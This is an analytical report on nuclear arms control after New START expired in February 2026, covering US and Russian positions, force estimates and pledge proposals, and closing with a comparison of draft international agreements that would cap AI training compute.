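The first American reactions were friendly. Trump had said in July 2025 that lifting nuclear restrictions was "a big problem for the world". On the day of Putin's offer, Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said it sounded "pretty good" but that the president would want to address it himself. On 5 October Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me". Secretary of State Marco Rubio met Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov two days after the offer, but neither announced any progress on arms control.

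The White House sent no formal reply. *Trump on New START* (Kimball, 2026) records that Trump was less interested by January. "If it expires, it expires," he told the New York Times, adding that he would make a better agreement and probably wanted "a couple of other players" in it. In the same interview he said he was willing to make a deal with Russia without China.

### What a year of restraint might have bought

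Gottemoeller favored accepting the offer mainly because Russia could upload, or put more warheads on missiles already deployed. She had served on the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel that found in its 2023 report to Congress that Russia's newer missiles had room for many more warheads and that its warhead factories had spare capacity. The United States was already planning how to respond to China's growing arsenal, and she thought it should not have to face "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time. She thought a year under the limits would keep Russia from starting one.

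According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025*, without the limits Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads and raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but this would not have raised its total under New START, which already counted each bomber as a single warhead. The ceilings therefore mainly kept Russia from adding warheads to its missiles, which takes longer.

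The commission found that Russia could expand its forces if it chose to, but the benefit of its offer also depended on what it would otherwise have done. If Moscow had no plan to upload warheads in 2026, it gave up nothing by making the offer, and the United States gained little beyond reassurance. American officials had faced the same doubt in 1977, when they defended restraint by pointing to Soviet missiles that might never have been built.

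Sokov made a more modest case. He called the arrangement largely symbolic and expected it to add only a "very small" degree of predictability, because new weapons on either side would take several years to affect the strategic balance. But members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were due to review it in April 2026, and a joint promise might have eased the complaint of those without nuclear weapons that the nuclear powers were not disarming. He saw "no discernible downsides". The CISAC commentary also favoured accepting the offer. It suggested that Trump tie his agreement to talks on future limits, and argued that the United States could still upload warheads in 2027 if the talks failed.

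### The critics

Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, named a downside of keeping New START's limits. To meet them, the Navy had disabled some missile tubes on its Ohio-class submarines and the Air Force had stripped the nuclear equipment from about a third of its B-52 bombers. Billingslea (2025) testified in *Arms Race 2.0* that reopening the tubes would take two to three years at best and that restoring the bombers would also be slow. "For as long as we abide by New START, this cannot happen," he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

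Gottemoeller replied that a year under the limits "does not prejudice our planning and preparation to upload". The two claims concern different work. Uploading adds warheads to missiles in service, and crews can prepare for it without breaking any limit, provided they do not load more than 1,550 warheads in total. Restoring a tube or a bomber adds a launcher that counts towards the limit of 800. Billingslea had the stronger argument about restoring launchers, and Sokov does not address it in his case for accepting.

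The harm from a one-year promise still looks small. It could have delayed a project of two to three years by a year at most, and only if Washington had otherwise been ready to start in February 2026. Billingslea wanted the government to finish a full review of nuclear policy before it accepted any limits. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, observed that the Pentagon's new defence strategy, published on 23 January, had only a brief passage on nuclear forces where such a review might have appeared. Billingslea had also served on the Strategic Posture Commission. He and Gottemoeller both stood by its report, which recommended preparing to upload warheads and planning to restore the submarines and bombers, so they disagreed mainly about timing. His testimony also somewhat supported Russia's old complaint about the conversions, since he was telling senators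 how to undo them.

Charles Richard, a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command, objected to the lack of inspections. Two days before the treaty expired, he told senators he would not recommend a one-year extension unless the verification procedures came back. A later answer in the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026), weakens his objection. Asked about the value of treaties for defence budgets, he said inspections did reduce the uncertainty in intelligence estimates, but that this was "very minor" compared with the freedom of Russia and China to build what no treaty covered.

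Refusing the offer would not have restored the inspections either, so Washington was choosing between limits it could partly check and no limits at all. The CISAC commentary made the argument more carefully, warning that confidence in the warhead count would decline with each year without inspections and recalling that Russia had broken the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That risk was modest over a single year, but it would have been a serious objection to renewing the promise repeatedly.

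Richard's real concern was the Russian weapons that New START did not cover. At the same hearing Timothy Morrison, another former Trump official, quoted Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in Trump's first term, as saying that the treaty limited only 45 per cent of Russia's nuclear arsenal but 92 per cent of America's. Most of the gap comes from short-range weapons, of which Russia has thousands. But the CISAC commentary puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads and the Russian at about 4,300, so a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads covers roughly 42 per cent of the American stockpile and 36 per cent of the Russian. Pompeo's figures seem to count stored warheads for long-range weapons as limited, although New START did not cap them.

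Russia has more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States by any count. When the Senate approved New START, it asked for a further agreement to address this imbalance, but no president has concluded one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called the imbalance an "intolerable disadvantage" the day after the treaty expired. Russia was also testing two weapons that New START did not cover, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Gottemoeller, who cited essays by Eric Edelman and Franklin Miller and by Greg Weaver among the complaints, answered that the negotiators had always meant to leave short-range weapons to the next treaty and that the new weapons had appeared after New START took effect. Both problems were reasons to seek another treaty, but it was unclear how dropping the limits on Russia's long-range missiles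 would help with either.

China was the more difficult problem. It had about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected around 1,500 by 2035. Richard said that staying under New START prevented the United States from "answering the challenge" this posed. Gottemoeller noted that the United States and Russia each had about 4,000 warheads in total and that China would need a decade to match the number they deployed. The critics were right that a two-country ceiling could not last if China kept building at that rate, but one more year under it would not be decisive. China refused to join any talks but urged Washington to accept the Russian offer.

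Morrison turned to enforcement and asked what the United States would do if Russia cheated. He reminded the committee that in the 1950s the government had built a factory near Denver for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and produced the first one within two years of breaking ground. American production had mostly stopped when that plant closed in 1989. Russia was making hundreds of warheads a year. Morrison argued that a country gains little from an agreement if it cannot respond quickly to cheating.

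Morrison's facts could as easily support the opposite conclusion. Shultz defended the SALT ceilings in 1985 by arguing that Moscow had open production lines, and a side that builds slowly has more to gain from a limit the other side keeps. Morrison's argument therefore depends on the expectation that Russia would have broken its promise. American monitoring since 2023 gave some evidence against a large breach but none against a small one.

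Some Republicans thought the treaty had never been worth keeping. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a colleague wrote to Rubio on 13 January that Moscow had violated New START and exploited its terms while the United States was constrained (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

### Congress and the missing inspections

Billingslea also argued that the president should not make such a promise alone. When the Senate approved New START, it declared, as it had with earlier arms treaties, that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. It also declared that any agreement changing the two countries' obligations under New START, including its timetable, "should be submitted to the Senate". Billingslea added that senators of both parties had historically rejected non-binding limits.

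Those declarations state the Senate's opinion and are more a political warning than a legal bar. A promise that creates no obligation does not clearly fall under either one, and once the treaty had expired there were no obligations left to change. The history is also more mixed than Billingslea suggested. Presidents had made such promises in 1977, 1980 and 1982, and in 1986 a majority of senators had asked Reagan to keep honoring his.

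Sokov thought a president could not bring back verification, including inspections, on his own authority and would probably need Congress, because it is funded through the federal budget. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* urged other governments to press Washington and Moscow to keep to the limits and "resume implementation of transparency measures". The commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, did not mention Congress as an obstacle.

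Sokov is probably right about visits to missile bases, which need aircraft, escorts, money and the legal protection that the treaty had given foreign inspectors. Other measures needed far less. The Biden administration published its totals in May 2023 without any new law and said it was ready to resume sending data and notices if Russia returned to compliance, though the treaty was still in force then. In 2009 the Obama administration had also told Congress that it could arrange a transition after START I without legislation. A president could plausibly have exchanged warhead totals with Moscow twice a year without legislation too. Nobody tested this, because Putin had not offered an exchange and Sokov thought Russia would almost certainly refuse one.

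### Abu Dhabi and the end of the treaty

On 4 February 2026 Russia's foreign ministry complained that Washington had deliberately left its ideas unanswered. That night two of Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and his son-in-law Jared Kushner, discussed New START with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about ending the war in Ukraine. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) cited unnamed sources on the outcome. One said both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new agreement. Two cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the plan. An American official said it would have to be "a handshake" because the law did not permit an extension.

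The State Department's arms control officials took no active part in the talks. A diplomat who had worked on the treaty might have asked what "observing the deal's terms" covered, since the terms included inspections and data exchanges that neither side had carried out for years. The envoys did agree to resume high-level contacts between the two militaries, which had been suspended since 2021, and the American military command in Europe announced this on 5 February.

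That afternoon Trump posted his own answer, writing that American experts should draw up a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending New START. He called the old treaty badly negotiated and said that it "is being grossly violated". His post rejected an extension of the treaty, which was legally impossible and which Putin had not proposed, and did not mention the treaty's limits. The Cyprus Mail nonetheless reported it as a rejection of Putin's offer. Leavitt said she was not aware of any deal to keep to the limits, but an American official told Axios that the United States had agreed to stay within them while it sought a new treaty.

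Moscow's position was no clearer. Peskov told reporters on 6 February that the two sides had reached an understanding in Abu Dhabi to "take responsible positions" and start talks soon. But when asked about an informal six-month deal, he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). That was hard to reconcile with Putin's offer, which had been informal from the start. Peskov may have meant that Moscow wanted Trump to make the promise publicly and would not rely on his envoys' word.

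Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, declined to confirm any temporary deal. "I know of no such agreement," he said, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). "That is still in the President's hands."

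## American and Russian forces since New START expired

Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, Russia has said that it is keeping to the treaty's limits, while the United States has not promised to do so. There is no public proof that either country has exceeded a limit. If both are still within the limits, they may have a tacit bargain, or they may just not have expanded their forces yet.

### Lavrov's promise and Yeaw's denial

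On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was respecting the treaty's central limits for now and would continue to do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits". According to Liang, he added that Moscow had reasons to believe Washington was in no hurry to abandon the limits.

Lavrov's condition covered only the numerical limits, whereas Putin had warned in September 2025 that American missile defences could also end the arrangement. Lavrov may not have meant to drop the broader condition, but a promise that depends on three published ceilings is much easier to judge than one that depends on "the existing balance of deterrence". He also asked for no American statement in return, so Russia could keep the promise without one.

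Six days later, Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, asked Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, about Russian reports of a gentlemen's agreement to keep abiding by the treaty. According to the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), Yeaw denied knowing of an agreement and left Trump free to make one. RFE/RL's *New START* reported his answer as a flat rejection, which is stronger than the transcript supports. The answer is poor evidence of what Trump's envoys told the Russians in Abu Dhabi, because the State Department's arms control officials had taken no active part in those talks. It is better evidence that Washington had made no public pledge, since Yeaw could easily have announced one.

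Earlier in the conversation Yeaw had said that little changed when the treaty ended "except that we are no longer bound" by its limits. He said Russia had not been bound before then either, which contradicts the State Department's position since 2023 that Russia's suspension was legally invalid. He said the Pentagon could now take steps such as putting more warheads on land-based missiles, making bombers nuclear-capable again and reopening submarine tubes, but that "all those decisions are yet to be made."

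Experts disagree about whether this amounted to refusing Putin's offer. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement in which Yeaw rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) says Washington never formally answered, and that its silence offended the Russians more than a flat refusal would have.

### Estimating the two forces

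Neither government has published totals since the treaty expired. The best independent estimates, from the Federation of American Scientists, put deployed warheads at about 1,770 for the United States as of February 2026 and about 1,796 for Russia as of March. Both totals are above the old ceiling of 1,550, but they do not show a breach because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, which New START did not count. The American total also includes about 100 short-range bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover.

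The table adjusts the estimates to follow the treaty's rules. The American missile figures come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The bomber figures are from 2022 and come from Lewis.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 400 | 892 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | 970 | 704 |
| Deployed heavy bombers, one warhead each | 43 | up to 70 |
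| Approximate total under treaty rules | 1,413 | up to 1,666 |
| Last total each government declared | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) |

The American estimate is close to the last declared figure, but the Russian estimate is not. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia "appears to remain below the limits" and attribute the gap between their figures and the treaty's to different ways of counting bombers. But they count 1,596 Russian warheads on missiles alone, which is 46 over the ceiling.

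This is weak evidence of a Russian breach. The researchers have to assume a typical load for each type of missile, and they warn that their confidence will fall as the last treaty data get older. An error of 3 to 8 per cent would explain the excess. The researchers also cannot confirm that Russia is under 1,550, just as the State Department could not for 2024.

The estimate of Russia's total stockpile also rose in 2026, by about 100 warheads to about 4,400. Most of the increase came from a revised estimate of its short-range weapons, after the US military published its own figure of about 4,600 for the whole arsenal, so it does not mean that Russia built that many warheads in a year.

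### Which steps would pass a limit

On 12 February, within a week of the treaty's expiry, Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 2/12/26* (2026) carried the headline that the Air Force was ready to make all its B-52s nuclear-capable and load several warheads on its land-based missiles "If Directed". On 3 March the United States test-fired a Minuteman III, its only land-based long-range missile, with two warheads, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). The United States had chosen to keep these missiles to one warhead each under New START, which let each side distribute its 1,550 warheads as it liked. The Air Force had occasionally flown similar tests, with several unarmed warheads on a Minuteman III, while the treaty was in force.

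The next table compares American forces under each option with the old limits. It starts from the totals published in May 2023, which were 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed delivery vehicles and 800 launchers in all.

| Step | Deployed warheads (limit 1,550) | Deployed delivery vehicles (limit 700) | All launchers (limit 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-test a missile with two warheads | No change | No change | No change |
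| Load all 800 available warheads on the 400 Minuteman IIIs | 1,819, over | 662 | 800 |
| Add one warhead to each of 220 submarine missiles | 1,639, over | 662 | 800 |
| Put single-warhead missiles in the 50 empty silos | 1,469 | 712, over | 800 |
| Reopen four tubes on each of 14 submarines, without loading them | 1,419 | 662 | 856, over |
| Make about 30 converted B-52s nuclear-capable again | up to 1,449 | up to 692 | about 830, over |

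Every step except the flight test would exceed one New START limit if the Pentagon carried it out in full. Adding warheads to only some missiles might not, since the Air Force could give 131 Minuteman IIIs a second warhead and reach exactly 1,550 deployed warheads. It may also want extra warheads only to make up for missing missiles. Sentinel, the Minuteman III's replacement, is years late, and the Air Force estimated in 2020 that a three-year delay could take about 85 missiles off alert. Giving 85 other missiles a second warhead would keep the warhead total the same.

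There is much less room under the limit of 800 launchers, so reopening tubes or restoring bombers would exceed it almost at once unless the United States retired something else. The Navy closed four of the 24 tubes on each submarine to meet New START. Lewis and Stein (2026) said in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the treaty ended, that the closures looked fairly easy to reverse because the Navy had not poured concrete into the tubes, whereas workers at Charleston had done so on the Sam Rayburn in 1985. But Billingslea's estimate of two to three years suggests that reversing them would not be quick.

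Lewis expected submarines returning to port to go out again with more warheads, and pointed out that the Russians would not know. This is a serious weakness in Lavrov's promise, which depends on American numbers. Moscow can no longer count the warheads on American submarines, which carry most of the deployed American force. It can see bombers and silos, and it can read American budgets and congressional testimony, but it might miss a modest increase in the warheads on submarines.

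No public report shows that the Pentagon has taken any of these steps beyond the flight test, and even the Russian government has not alleged that it has. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington had not officially announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed it was ready to upload them and convert aircraft (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Гатилов*, 2026).

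Russia is in nearly the opposite position. It had 540 deployed delivery vehicles in its last declaration, so it could add 160 without exceeding the limit of 700. But it was only one warhead below the limit of 1,550, and if that total still holds, almost any net addition of warheads would exceed it. On 12 May Russia announced a successful flight of the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile it is building to replace the Soviet-era SS-18. It was the first known success since April 2022. The test did not change any of these totals, and replacing old missiles one for one would not change the launcher count.

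Forecasts of a rapid build-up should be read with some care. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The weapons that could be added within weeks are mostly bomber weapons, which New START hardly counted. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia would need months to load its submarines fully and several years to change the warheads on all its land-based missiles.

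Lewis thinks Russia violated New START by deploying its Oreshnik missile in Belarus, and complains that Putin treats the missile as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him. The treaty's definitions and its procedures for settling such disputes expired with it, so some weapons now fall outside any agreed definition. Putin offered to keep only the numerical limits, which left no agreement on what counts as a "deployed" launcher. There was similarly no agreement after 1982 on which clauses of SALT II still applied.

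### Contacts without negotiations

Washington wanted a wider agreement. Yeaw divided the warheads of the United States, Russia and China into long-range and short-range, and New START had covered only the American and Russian long-range ones. His department proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, and the Arms Control Association suggested that they could be held through the P5 process, the existing dialogue among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May Trump said he had raised a three-way cap on warheads with Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, and got "a very positive response" (WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*).

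Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said in June that Russia was receiving signals that the United States might discuss some questions of strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone. He added that no dialogue was under way and that a full one would require Washington to change its policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026).

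The six-month understanding reported from Abu Dhabi would have run out around 5 August, but neither government seems to have treated the date as a deadline. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good", 2026) cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. If Trump's envoys did make a handshake deal, nobody publicly extended it or expressed regret that it had lapsed.

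Later that month Ryabkov said that Russia remained open to a political solution in the right conditions. He also said Putin had always linked renewing strategic dialogue to a general repair of relations with Washington (RIA Novosti, *Россия открыта для диалога по стратегической стабильности, заявил Рябков*, 2026). By October he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks (RIA Novosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

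*CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that on 11 November Russia and its partners in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of former Soviet states, issued a declaration regretting that the Russian initiative to preserve New START's status quo "was not implemented". The Kremlin published the declaration, which makes it hard to argue that Moscow believed it had a mutual arrangement with Washington. The declaration does not withdraw Lavrov's promise, which did not depend on such an arrangement.

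### Two sentences from Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in that format. The four points of their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover United Nations reform, petroleum, the International Criminal Court and, last, nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

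They set no limits, and did not mention New START's numbers or a date for the dialogue. Only the promise of a three-way dialogue was new. The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and all five recognised nuclear powers had repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

Trump told Fox News that morning that China would stop building only if he cut 2,000 American weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* also described the gap between the arsenals as an obstacle, because China has little reason to accept limits while its own is so much smaller. Perhaps the most hopeful detail, noted in Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), was that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual position that the two larger powers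 must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

Such dialogues have a poor record. Washington broke off its talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China held one meeting with the Americans in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing arms sales to Taiwan. American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026, but to discuss American allegations about Chinese nuclear tests. The day after the summit, Ryabkov said it might become a starting point, but there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)).

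### Proposals for a new pledge

Lewis proposed using the promised dialogue to set an informal ceiling. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents would each state that his country will keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two do the same, and each government would list the systems it counts. Compliance could be checked by satellite. By Lewis's count, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so none of them would have to dismantle any. The American and Russian figures date from September 2022, and he treats them as still accurate.

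The pledge would constrain both China and the United States. China has about 150 more land-based launchers than missiles to put in them. Filling them all would bring its total to about 642, after which it could add fewer than 60. The United States could not fill its 50 empty silos or load all 56 reopened submarine tubes without giving up something else. The Strategic Posture Commission and critics of New START wanted to keep those options open, partly because of China. Lewis admits that the pledge would not limit warheads and that the old counting rules fit Chinese forces awkwardly. He also recalls that in late 2009 the White House proposed a short, politically binding promise not to build beyond START I's limits. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. A pledge without inspections would avoid that objection.

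Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, went further in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026). He called on Britain and France as well as the three Shenzhen powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and to promise not to add warheads to existing long-range systems. Meanwhile, Washington and Moscow would negotiate a successor to New START.

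Kimball's freeze would cover the warheads that Lewis leaves out, and uploading them is the quickest way for either the United States or Russia to expand. But satellites cannot verify a warhead freeze, and the countries would have to agree on a starting point. The argument over whether the Soviet Union should be held to 2,250, 2,400 or 2,504 delivery vehicles under SALT II shows how difficult that can be, even after both sides have declared their forces. China has never declared its own. It would also have to stay at about 600 warheads while the United States and Russia kept several thousand, and France and Britain would have to reverse recent decisions to enlarge their arsenals. Lewis's ceiling would require less of these countries and seems more likely to be considered.

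### Observance or inertia

Two countries can be under the same limit for different reasons. They may have exchanged promises, as Carter and Brezhnev did over SALT II in 1980. One may have made a promise that depends on the other's conduct without getting a promise in return, which was the Soviet position after December 1986. Or neither may have had a reason to exceed the limit yet.

By these distinctions, the United States and Russia have made no reciprocal pledge since New START expired, though Russia has made a unilateral, conditional one. Russia's conduct counts as observance of the launcher ceiling, but this has required little restraint, since Russia has 540 launchers under a ceiling of 700 and its new missiles keep arriving late. The warhead ceiling would be a better test of Russian restraint, but the outside evidence is too rough to show whether Russia has stayed under it.

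American conduct looks more like inertia than a decision to observe the limits. The United States emptied silos, closed submarine launch tubes and converted bombers to meet them, and those changes take time and money to undo. A government that wanted Russia to keep its promise had good reason to say that it was keeping the limits too, but the Trump administration said that it had not decided. Some evidence does suggest a deliberate choice. An American official told Axios in February that Washington had agreed to stay within the limits, and ten months would have been enough to put more warheads on some submarines. If the Navy has not done so, somebody may have decided against it.

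No American weapon is known to have been retired in 2026 to make room under a ceiling. In 1985 the sea trials of the submarine Alaska forced Reagan to choose between the SALT II limit and keeping an older submarine, and his choice showed Moscow whether he would stay within the limit. Nothing has yet forced Trump to make a similar choice. Unless the Pentagon offset it, the first reopened submarine tube or restored bomber probably would, and it would also give Moscow the reason Lavrov named for ending Russia's restraint. The year of restraint that Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027.

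## Legal forms for a limit on AI training compute

The ceilings described so far covered weapons that governments owned or tests that they conducted. A ceiling on artificial intelligence would mostly restrict private companies, so a president who promised one to another country would need some power over those companies at home. Researchers have proposed several international agreements on AI ceilings since 2023, and most would cap the computing power used to train a model.

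### What the ceiling would count

Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal values, called weights, to improve its answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). An engineer can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed, the running time and the share of that time the chips spend working.

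*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

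*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the usual reasons for capping compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a compute ceiling takes effect before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Compute therefore serves as a proxy for danger that outsiders can count, as launchers did in SALT.

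Training compute is a less exact proxy for what the parties want to limit than launchers are, and it becomes less exact every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after an agreement would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Most drafts therefore include a way to lower the ceiling. One would have the parties review it each year in Geneva, and some specialists want revisions every couple of months.

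Experts also disagree about which operations to count. A ceiling on the first round of training would not limit post-training (further training of a finished model) or the computing a model does to answer a question, and a company can improve a model by increasing either.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four recent proposals whose outright bans start at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. By contrast, the three rival Soviet totals under SALT II differed by about 11 per cent. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The strictest of the four proposed bans would have stopped two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

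### Three drafts compared

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues recommended provisions for a "conditional AI safety treaty". That November, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft agreement with fifteen articles. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concentrates on how a compute limit should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
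|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training; approval and monitoring above 10²² | Set by government AI safety institutes; above it, audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | An upper limit, with no number |
| Legal form | Binding agreement between states | Treaty | Signed agreement, assumed to include NATO members and China |
| What must happen first | Refers to entry into force but sets no condition for it | Not specified, though the United States and China must join | Not specified |
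| How a party leaves | 12 months' notice after extraordinary events, giving up or disabling its large chip clusters | Not specified | 4 months' notice after extraordinary events; the limit ends after 5 years unless the parties extend it by 2 |

The November 2025 draft has the substance of a treaty, though not the name. Each party would have to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from training above the ceiling, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the text a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses the term and says that its writers "are not well-versed in international law".

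The missing condition for entry into force could cause the same trouble it caused under SALT II. The draft treats further training of models made before the agreement "entered into force" as post-training, which has the lower ceiling of 10²³. If Washington and Beijing observed the text informally while awaiting ratification, there would be no such date, and each could argue that a particular model fell under whichever ceiling suited it.

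The draft also lets the United States and China amend the agreement for every party if both agree. The head of its technical body could change a ceiling immediately for 30 days, after which either country could veto the change. Fast revision makes sense when the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, but the Senate would be approving a ceiling that a president could later change without its consent. Senators who insist on approving militarily significant limits as treaties would probably attach a condition about such changes. A political commitment avoids this problem because the two presidents can change it whenever they agree.

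Finke bases the time allowed for withdrawal on how long data centres take to build. The fastest large AI data centre so far took around four months, so a party that saw an outsider catching up would need to be able to leave within about that time. Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder, because a departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. In the United States, companies own nearly all of this hardware, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

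In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to the full agreement. American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate the ban on training only after that, while testing ways to verify it. In the voluntary stage, they would therefore share information without limiting training, whereas in SALT II's informal years the United States and the Soviet Union kept most of the ceilings but never exchanged updated totals.

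Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review think treaties are out of reach for now and prefer non-binding declarations and shared standards. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty anyway because the risks are severe and cross borders. Finke argues that if no party can switch off another's chips, the main reason to keep an agreement is that breaking it would damage a government's reputation. Bradley and colleagues argue that this applies to non-binding promises too, so on Finke's assumptions the choice between a treaty and a non-binding agreement may matter less than it seems.

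### What a president could promise alone

In September 2026, before President Trump met Xi Jinping, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier AI, the most advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). All 17 were Democrats, and they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). Seventeen senators are about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty needs if every senator votes.

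A president could instead make a political commitment or exchange parallel statements with Xi. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act would be less of an obstacle to a compute limit than to missile limits, even if the president chose a binding executive agreement, because it concerns armed forces and armaments and most training runs are civilian.

Trump could keep part of such a promise by ordering the Pentagon and the Energy Department's laboratories not to train a model above a ceiling, much as Reagan had the Navy retire the Sam Rayburn. But companies train the leading American models, and a promise to China does not give the president authority over those companies.

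Ratifying a treaty would not automatically give the government power over training runs either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not enforce a treaty obligation as domestic law when neither the treaty nor Congress had given it that effect. The November 2025 draft would require parties to pass any statutes needed to punish banned research. An ordinary law granting power over training runs may therefore matter more for an AI ceiling than the Senate's consent to a treaty.

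### Existing powers over companies

Export controls are the strongest tool the government has used so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which the company restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department needed no new law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers software and technology as well as goods, allows controls that further American foreign policy, and leaves courts little room to review them. The Biden administration had come closer to a compute limit in January 2025 with a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

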